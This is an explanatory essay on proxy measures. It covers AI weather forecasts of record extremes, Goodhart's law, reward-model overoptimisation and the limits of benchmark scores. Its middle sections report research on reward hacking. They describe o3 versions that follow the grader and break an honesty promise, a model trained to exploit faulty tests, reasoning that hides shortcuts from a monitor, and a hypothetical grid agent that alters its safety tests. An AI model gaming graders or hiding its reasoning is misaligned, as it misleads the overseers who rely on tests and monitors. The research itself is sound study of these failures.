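Conventional weather models solve physical equations for the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn patterns from past weather data and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Researchers usually compare the two on WeatherBench, a benchmark built on ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather since 1979. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was the first AI model to beat the Centre's high-resolution forecast, HRES, on several of the benchmark's main scores.

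GraphCast's training loss is a squared error, so its forecasts tend towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will bring a 20 m/s wind to one of two neighbouring places, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one place is right half the time. The other half, it is wrong in both places and the total squared error is 400 + 400 = 800, so the average error is 400. Forecasting no storm also gives 400. Forecasting 10 m/s in both places gives the lowest error of the three, 100 + 100 = 200, although that weather cannot occur.

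Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how it weakens a forecast in general. Scale the weather so that its standard deviation is 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with what happens. The average squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2ρσ

which is smallest at σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast varies only 60% as much as the weather does. Small features suffer most, because they are harder to predict and a small shift puts them entirely in the wrong place. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that a displacement of 50 km costs about 1,600 times as much for a storm system as for a planet-sized wave of equal strength.

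Subich and colleagues then continued GraphCast's training with a different loss. It scores the strength of features at each scale separately from how well they match the actual weather, so weakening features whose position the model can't predict no longer improves the score. The original model's five-day forecasts were too smooth at scales below about 1,250 km. The new version kept realistic detail down to about 160 km, below which it produced too much variation. Both versions placed tropical cyclones equally well, but the original made them too weak, and the new version largely corrected this. Forecasts of extreme wind also improved. Temperature extremes were realistic in both versions. Because the architecture and data were the same, these results are strong evidence that the original loss had caused the excessive smoothing and the weak storms.

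WeatherBench's standard scores did little to reveal the problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the benchmark sound in many respects, because its data are extensive and meteorological theory guides the choice of variables. But the default scores do not test whether a forecast is physically plausible, and they often penalise errors on rare, damaging events too lightly. Users have mostly compared single forecasts without the uncertainty estimates that energy planners need. The scores also leave out the consequences of errors and the time it takes to produce a forecast. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a high rank does not by itself show that a model is ready for use, though WeatherBench lets users add metrics suited to their own decisions.

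### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on weather more extreme than anything in the local archive. For every land location outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They then looked for later values beyond those limits and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. A single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring places and times, so these are not counts of separate weather events.

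The study compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes). GraphCast and FuXi also did better on temperature at most lead times. But HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar.

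Zhang and colleagues mention that squared error smooths forecasts, but they mainly blame poor extrapolation. They think the AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, so their forecasts level off near the most extreme values in the training data, whereas physical equations still hold beyond those values. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, quotes Fischer calling the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

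### Averaging or extrapolation?

Averaging alone would produce much of this pattern. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the local record is 39.5 °C. The best forecast under squared error is their average, 39 °C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 41 °C, so the forecast is on average 2 °C too low. On days that break it by more than 2 °C, the forecast is 3 °C too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecaster knows the probabilities exactly. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, raising the threshold can never shrink this bias.

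HRES avoids this problem because it calculates one possible course of the weather instead of an average over many. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with the average of the European Centre's own ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For record-breaking heat, HRES forecast higher temperatures than that average in more than 80% of cases and had much smaller errors. The ensemble uses physical equations throughout, so limits in training data cannot explain why its average underestimates records.

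Selecting cases by their outcome favours models that predict many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues ran other checks. HRES also did better when they counted false alarms as well as missed records, and it was again more accurate when they selected cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record.

These checks do not settle how much useful information the AI forecasts contain. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used 2020 weather to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities, assuming that a higher forecast never means lower values are more likely. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time they considered. GraphCast's forecasts were too mild, but they still distinguished dangerous days from ordinary ones. Like AUC, this measure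 ignores calibration, so it describes what a forecaster could achieve after correcting the output. Biegert and colleagues also fitted the correction to the data they used for the test. In a parallel study of 2022, HRES remained best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the AI models at longer ones.

The choice of reference data can also change which model has the smaller error. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against the European Centre's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for all models. For heat records two days ahead, the typical error against ERA5 was 1.42 °C for GraphCast and 2.27 °C for HRES. Against the operational analysis, the errors for the same events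 were 1.40 °C and 0.87 °C. For observed wind records, however, HRES had smaller errors under either reference.

There is less direct evidence for a limit on extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which FourCastNet, another AI model, predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. But they also report that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because its global training data included similar weather elsewhere. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* also credits learning from other regions.

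A result from Zhang and colleagues also suggests that extrapolation doesn't fully explain the bias. The operational version of GraphCast was trained further on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year 2020, yet it still showed the same bias on that year's record-breaking weather.

### Probabilistic training and other remedies

If averaging is the main cause, models trained to predict a whole distribution should do better on records, even with similar training data. Zhang and colleagues expected that such models would probably face similar difficulties with extrapolation. Several now exist, and many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

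CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second rewards spread, so the model does not gain by always returning the same value. In the rain example, forecasting the true probabilities gives an average CRPS of 4.5, compared with 5 for a definite forecast of no rain and 9 for one of 5 mm.

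Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022, comparing them with the European Centre's ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. The average of this outcome is the probability of a record, so minimising the average squared error here leads to the correct probability.

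| Record-breaking heat, 2022 | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

Both AI ensembles were also well calibrated for records, whereas the raw physics ensemble gave records too low a probability and the statistically corrected version gave them too high a probability. After the correction, the physics ensemble no longer missed most of the records it had missed before, so much of that deficit was also due to poor calibration.

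Measurements from 5,778 weather stations confirmed the advantage, but about half of the heat records at the stations were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the comparison was mixed, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. ERA5 and the operational analysis each contained more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 appeared in both, and a probabilistic loss cannot resolve that disagreement about what the weather was.

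Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles further beyond the records, on forecasts of heat, cold and wind. They used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond a threshold. Two days ahead, the AI models were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble at the old heat record, and 55–62% better at a threshold two standard deviations above it. Ten days ahead, the advantage at the old record was only 2–10%. Wind results varied, and one small AI model was 29% worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead.

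Much of the improvement for heat came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. This accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the old record, two days ahead. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is different from predicting the records that do occur. At the highest heat threshold, only 28 observations remained, some probably from the same heatwave. The evidence for cold was more direct, because all four models improved on the extremes that occurred at the corresponding threshold.

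These results contradict a general claim that AI models cannot forecast events that exceed local records. They do not show that extrapolation is harmless, particularly for tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall, which neither study tested. A proper scoring rule ensures only that the true probabilities score best on average, so a model trained on few examples of an extreme event may still estimate that event's probability badly.

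Developers can also give extremes more weight in the loss, but they have to set the threshold for an extreme before they see the outcomes. A score that counted only days when a record was set would favour a model that predicted a record every day. Weighting errors by the harm they cause requires someone to judge that harm, which differs between users. A calibrated probability avoids this difficulty because each user can apply their own threshold to it.

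Reporting several metrics shows where a model is weak, but the metrics may rank models differently. For wind forecasts two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, one of the four AI ensembles, was 19.5% worse than the physics ensemble on the ordinary CRPS and 18.9% better on its version for records. A wind-farm operator and an office that issues storm warnings could reasonably choose different models.

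## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard

A proxy can track its goal well in ordinary data and stop doing so once someone optimises it. Suppose longer essays in a school are usually better, so word count is a fair proxy for quality. If a program generates a thousand essays and keeps the longest, that essay will probably be padded. The correlation came from pupils who were not trying to write long essays, so it is weak evidence about the unusual essays that a search for length finds.

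### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace this modern version to 1996. They trace its main ideas to earlier work by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and the psychologist Donald Campbell, who introduced the term internal validity.

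In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, all of which can occur in the essay example. In the *regressional* form, the proxy contains noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for luck. In the *extremal* form, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values: a 900-word essay may be better than a 300-word one, but a 9,000-word essay is not better still. In the *causal* form, proxy and goal share a cause. Well-informed pupils write more and also write better, but adding words does not make anyone better informed. In the *adversarial* form, someone manipulates the proxy, as when pupils pad their essays to get higher marks from the marking software.

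### Picking the best of many

The regressional form has a simple mathematical model. Let V be the true value of a candidate, such as an answer, and let the proxy be

M = V + e

where V and the error e are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest M.

The standard deviation of M is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest M among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. V and e contribute equally to M, so on average half of the winner's score is value and half is luck, which makes its expected V about 1.8. The proxy overstates the gain twofold, but the winner is still far better than an average candidate.

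In general, the expected V of a candidate with score M is

M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

when both means are zero. If the error had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the winner's M would average 7.9 and its V only 0.8. Noisier proxies waste more of the search. But V never falls as M rises under this formula, so normally distributed noise alone cannot explain a case where optimisation makes things worse.

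### How the goal can stall or fall

A different kind of error changes the result. Suppose the proxy is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, but the remaining one has a flaw that adds anywhere up to several hundred points to its score. Statisticians call an error distribution *heavy-tailed* when very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The table compares the winner's expected value under the two kinds of error.

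| Candidates | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, rare but huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none is flawed, and the program usually finds an excellent one. With 10,000, at least one is almost certainly flawed, and the program picks a flawed candidate because of its flaw, even though its value is no better than average. The second proxy is therefore useless under a hard enough search, although it is far more accurate on a typical candidate. An accuracy check on a few hundred ordinary candidates could easily miss the problem.

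In this example the goal only returns to its starting level, but it can fall further if the proxy leaves out something valuable that competes with what it measures. Suppose a system writes ten-sentence answers in which a sentences give references and the other b = 10 − a give reasoning. The proxy counts only the sentences that give references. Let the value of an answer be √a + √b, so that each extra sentence of either kind adds less than the one before. The value is 4.24 with two sentences of references, rises to 4.47 with five, and falls to 3.16 with ten, while the proxy rises throughout. Gao and colleagues mention a theoretical study by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which, under certain conditions, leaving features out of a proxy leads to an unlimited loss of value.

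Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced a trade-off of this kind in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response. During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

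The model had mostly stopped giving answers. After training, 10.9% of its responses ended with a properly formatted yes or no, down from 90% before. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept increasing with length past that limit. The responses grew until they reached the limit, leaving no room for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but the higher figure is based on only about 35 answers.

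The experiment is an extreme case, because the reward did not depend on correctness and few developers would choose such a reward. But it shows that a model's accuracy can collapse even when there is little evidence that it has lost the underlying ability.

### The rise and fall of reward-model scores

Developers of chatbots usually have a better proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure what happens as this optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used another model's judgments instead.

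This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways and scored the results with the gold model. *Best-of-n* generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the examples above. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself in many small steps.

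To measure how far optimisation had moved the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the optimised system makes its own outputs than the original model did. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With d = √KL, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

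reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then declines, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence, which requires far more candidates. If the peak came at 1,100 candidates, for instance, losing the whole gain would take about 70 billion. The number of candidates required therefore limits how far best-of-n can optimise the proxy. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

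Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. As optimisation proceeds, the responses become less like the reward model's training data, so its scores become less reliable. The researchers rule out simple noise as the only cause, because with noise alone the gold score would have kept rising. The gold score declined less with larger proxy reward models, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

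Later work found the same pattern in systems trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to such systems, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality, so a preference for long answers does not fully explain it.

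Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far to optimise for a given amount of preference data. They proved that if the true values of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is now the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With a perfect measure and σ = 1, the first term gives a limit of 2.69 for the best of 100 candidates, close to the true average of 2.51. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit because the data do not contain enough information about which responses are better, so the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

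The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test does not establish the exact formula, though tests with larger proxies favoured the square root. With either formula, the returns from more data diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only about 40%.

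In both gold-model experiments, the gold model defines what is good, so the experiments cannot measure how far human labels differ from what people want. As with the cost of care, that gap would remain even if the reward model reproduced the labels perfectly.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Several researchers have looked for conditions under which optimising a proxy can never reduce the true reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy "unhackable" if no change in a system's behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of the result, this condition is very restrictive because, apart from trivial cases, the proxy and the true reward must rank all possible policies (rules for choosing outputs, possibly at random) identically.

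A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still give the worse of two policies a higher score. For example, three answers have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. One policy always gives the middle answer. Another gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The first policy has the higher average proxy score, 0.6 to 0.55, but the second has the higher average true value, 0.55 to 0.5. This conflict would not arise if a system could only choose one answer and always give it. The example shows that such a conflict is possible, but a proxy that is hackable in this sense may still lead to good behaviour in practice.

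Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues took a less demanding approach. They start from an existing policy under which the proxy and the goal are correlated, and define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the goal worse off than under that policy. They showed that staying close to the starting policy can prevent this. A short calculation shows how such a guarantee works. Measure both proxy and goal in standard deviations, and let r be their correlation under the starting policy. If optimisation raises the proxy by g, then

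gain in goal ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the distribution of outputs has changed. It is the average of (w − 1)² over the original distribution, where w is an output's new probability divided by its original probability.

Suppose the correlation between proxy and goal is r = 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed. For the best of four candidates, g is 1.03 and χ² is 1.29, so the goal improves by at least 0.14 standard deviations. For the best of 100, g is 2.51 but χ² is 49, and the formula allows the goal to fall by 2.2 standard deviations in the worst case. If proxy and goal are jointly normal, the goal instead improves by 2.0. A developer cannot tell from the correlation in ordinary data which of the two will happen, and that correlation becomes weaker evidence as the outputs move away from those data.

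Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed "consequentialist" objective, which scores outcomes and ignores how the system brought them about, will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about what people value. In one example, a coding agent for an energy grid is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes improve its measured record but make a major blackout more likely.

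In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is safe with probability s, independently of the others, and the system can bring it about with probability a. If the system is to produce safe outcomes with probability at least t, the objective must contain at least

(1/a) × [t log₂(t/s) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the designer's values. The expression in brackets is the information needed to pick out safe outcomes. The factor 1/a arises because most of those outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many alternatives.

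The size of this limit depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If s is 1%, t is 50% and a is one in a billion, the limit is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger totals because they think that safe outcomes are much rarer than this and that describing even one might take terabytes.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because it means that learning whether one outcome is good provides no information about any other. Real reward models generalise. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, proxies trained on one set of prompts improved responses to different ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, the factor 1/a does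 not shrink. But values are still independent between groups, so the extension covers only a limited kind of generalisation.

The theorem also assumes that the objective is fixed before the system learns about its environment, and that the system then finds the best policy for that objective. Today's deployed models do not explicitly maximise an objective, and developers can revise a reward when they see what it produces. The paper is therefore better evidence of a possible danger from very capable optimisers than of how current systems will behave. It also contains a more hopeful theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", which states that given any information about the designer's values, however little, some proxy optimised to a limited degree does better than no optimisation. The theorem does not provide a way to find that proxy or the right degree of optimisation.

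### Models that follow the grader

In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which the system itself manipulates the proxy. Newer models can reason about how their work will be scored, and developers now train them extensively on tasks such as programming, where an automated grader checks the results. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards, so both receive the same training score.

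*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its users or the company's leadership. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one thing and the users or leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party on short programming tasks.

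Across 14 programming tests of OpenAI's o3, versions from later in a training run without safety training sided more with the grader than earlier versions did, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed relatively little. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with its supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
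|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A related experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Training it to exploit faulty tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are strong evidence that training can increase this tendency, because the comparison changes only what the model has learned about the grader. They mostly cover programming tasks, and the versions of o3 tested were not the ones the public used. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents made one side more persuasive.

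Optimisation can also spoil the measures that developers use to detect cheating. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of improper shortcuts. In one small training run at Google, the model's training score also depended on this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

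If those features tracked the number of shortcuts exactly, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that scoring the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of any released model.

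Some released models also cheat in tests. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected the highest rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same set-up. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because a model might cheat less when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Stopping early and improving the proxy

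Many developers would reply that they can keep using proxies, because moderate optimisation captures most of the benefit. The evidence largely supports them for ordinary reward models. In the example with rare but huge errors, picking the best of 100 achieved 2.27, about 90% of the 2.51 possible with a perfect measure. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose substantially before it fell, and better reward models reduced the decline. They also tried a penalty on KL divergence, a common way to keep a model near its starting point. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

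Stopping early works only if the developer can tell when true quality has peaked. The proxy score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising past the peak. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model, but a developer has to use a separate measure, such as fresh human judgments of a sample of outputs. The formula from Aouad and colleagues helps set a budget in advance, but it depends on quantities such as p that are hard to estimate, and they have not yet tested it with human preferences.

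Whether a better proxy is easy to find depends on the cause of the failure. In the example with huge errors, the program could reject impossible scores. A similar precaution did not work for the legal model, because its reward lacked a necessary component. Sahoo and Shenk had capped the reward for each feature at three standard deviations above its usual level, but the responses ran out of space before they were long enough to reach the cap on the length reward. They suggest adding a reward for correct or properly formatted answers.

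Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kinds of responses it now has to judge. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up to d. Splitting the optimisation this way would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

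None of these remedies deals fully with a model that follows its grader. More training examples of the same kind would not help if the grader and the developer agree on all of them. Stopping training earlier might help, since the early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader's preferences, but it would also give up any abilities the model would have gained later. The most direct remedy is to correct cases where the grader rewards something the developer does not want, and finding them requires evidence from outside the grader. That evidence can also become less reliable if the developer keeps choosing the version that does best on the same set of human checks, because this selection optimises for those checks.

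## What a score on held-out data establishes

The most common evidence from outside the training process is a score on *held-out* data, examples that developers keep back from training and use to judge the finished model. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the modern form of this practice to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA, disappointed by AI researchers' earlier promises, began to judge progress on shared problems with test examples that the models had not seen. Such a score can be good evidence of how a model will perform on further cases from the same source, but only under certain conditions.

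### From test error to expected error

The *empirical error* of a model f, written R̂(f), is its average loss on the test examples. The *expected error* is its average loss over the whole population that those examples come from:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

E stands for the average over all possible cases (X, Y). Developers can calculate R̂ but want to know R. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring R from R̂. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on them. The examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

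How many are enough depends on the precision the claim needs. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90% accuracy on 1,000 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 1.9 percentage points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 88% and 92%. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than comparing them on different items, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. Suppose one model alone is right on 25 of the 1,000 items and the other alone is right on 15. Their scores differ by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the test does not show which is better.

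These formulas fail if the items are not independent. Suppose a hospital tests a model on ten X-rays from each of 100 patients, and the model gets a patient's images either all right or all wrong. The 1,000 images then carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin is 5.9 points. If the hospital also splits its images into training and test sets at random rather than by patient, the model will have trained on other X-rays of the patients it is tested on.

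### Leakage, duplicates and faulty scoring

*Leakage* occurs when the data contain information about the answer that the model would not have in real use. Liao and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an open bank account and receives the account number as an input. Leakage can also occur in forecasting. If developers shuffle daily prices before splitting them into training and test sets, the model may train on Thursday's and Saturday's prices and then be tested on Friday's.

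Duplicates are a simpler fault. In their 2021 review, Liao and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures, which found that 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Without the duplicates, performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms. If a share c of the test items also appeared in training, the score is

c × accuracy on seen items + (1 − c) × accuracy on new items

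A model that correctly answers 95% of the questions in its training data and 60% of new ones will score 74% on a test if 40% of the test questions were in its training data. Language models are especially prone to this *contamination* because developers train them on text from the web, which includes many benchmark questions and answers. Outsiders can seldom measure how much of a test was in a model's training data, since few developers publish that data.

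Wrong labels in the test set have a less predictable effect. In a yes-or-no task where 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* scores 0.05 + 0.9*a* on average. A perfect model scores 95%, and a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.8, but the better model still tends to score higher. Systematic errors are worse because a model can raise its score by reproducing them. Liao and colleagues thought it unclear how much label errors distort scores in practice.

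Label errors may mainly affect certain kinds of case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist reviewed the images and found that only 60% of those showing degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal. A model trained on the labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for that disease. The disease also has subtle signs, so the label errors may explain only part of the gap.

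Tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, have more parts that can go wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed scoring. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. This can happen when a program checks only the final state of the records, since the right response to some requests is to change nothing. A score of 45% on those tasks would therefore be only seven percentage points better than doing nothing.

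Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. Caban cites an experiment on retail tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The margin of error for a single run does not include this variation. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

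### Weak baselines

A model's score may be accurate and still give a false impression of progress if the comparison is unfair. Liao and colleagues found this problem in many fields. In one comparison of information retrieval methods, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural method developed up to 2019. In recommender systems, a well-tuned older method beat all the newer ones. Researchers had often tuned their own methods carefully and barely tuned the older ones.

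Small implementation details can also affect scores more than the advances that researchers report. Minor training improvements together raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, by 4 points, which put it ahead of designs that had been considered better. In machine translation, changing the settings used to compute the BLEU metric changed scores by up to 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one benchmark were 0.14 points apart.

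Human baselines also vary. Five people who labelled images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, had error rates between 2.7% and 8.1%. A model with an error rate of 5% would be better than two of them and worse than the other three.

### Test reuse and the rebuilt ImageNet

Researchers have reused the same test sets for years and kept the ideas that scored well, so the test data are no longer independent of the models. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their results on 1,000 test items vary independently. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 points, and the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring model will therefore score about 92.4% even though its true accuracy is 90%, which is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

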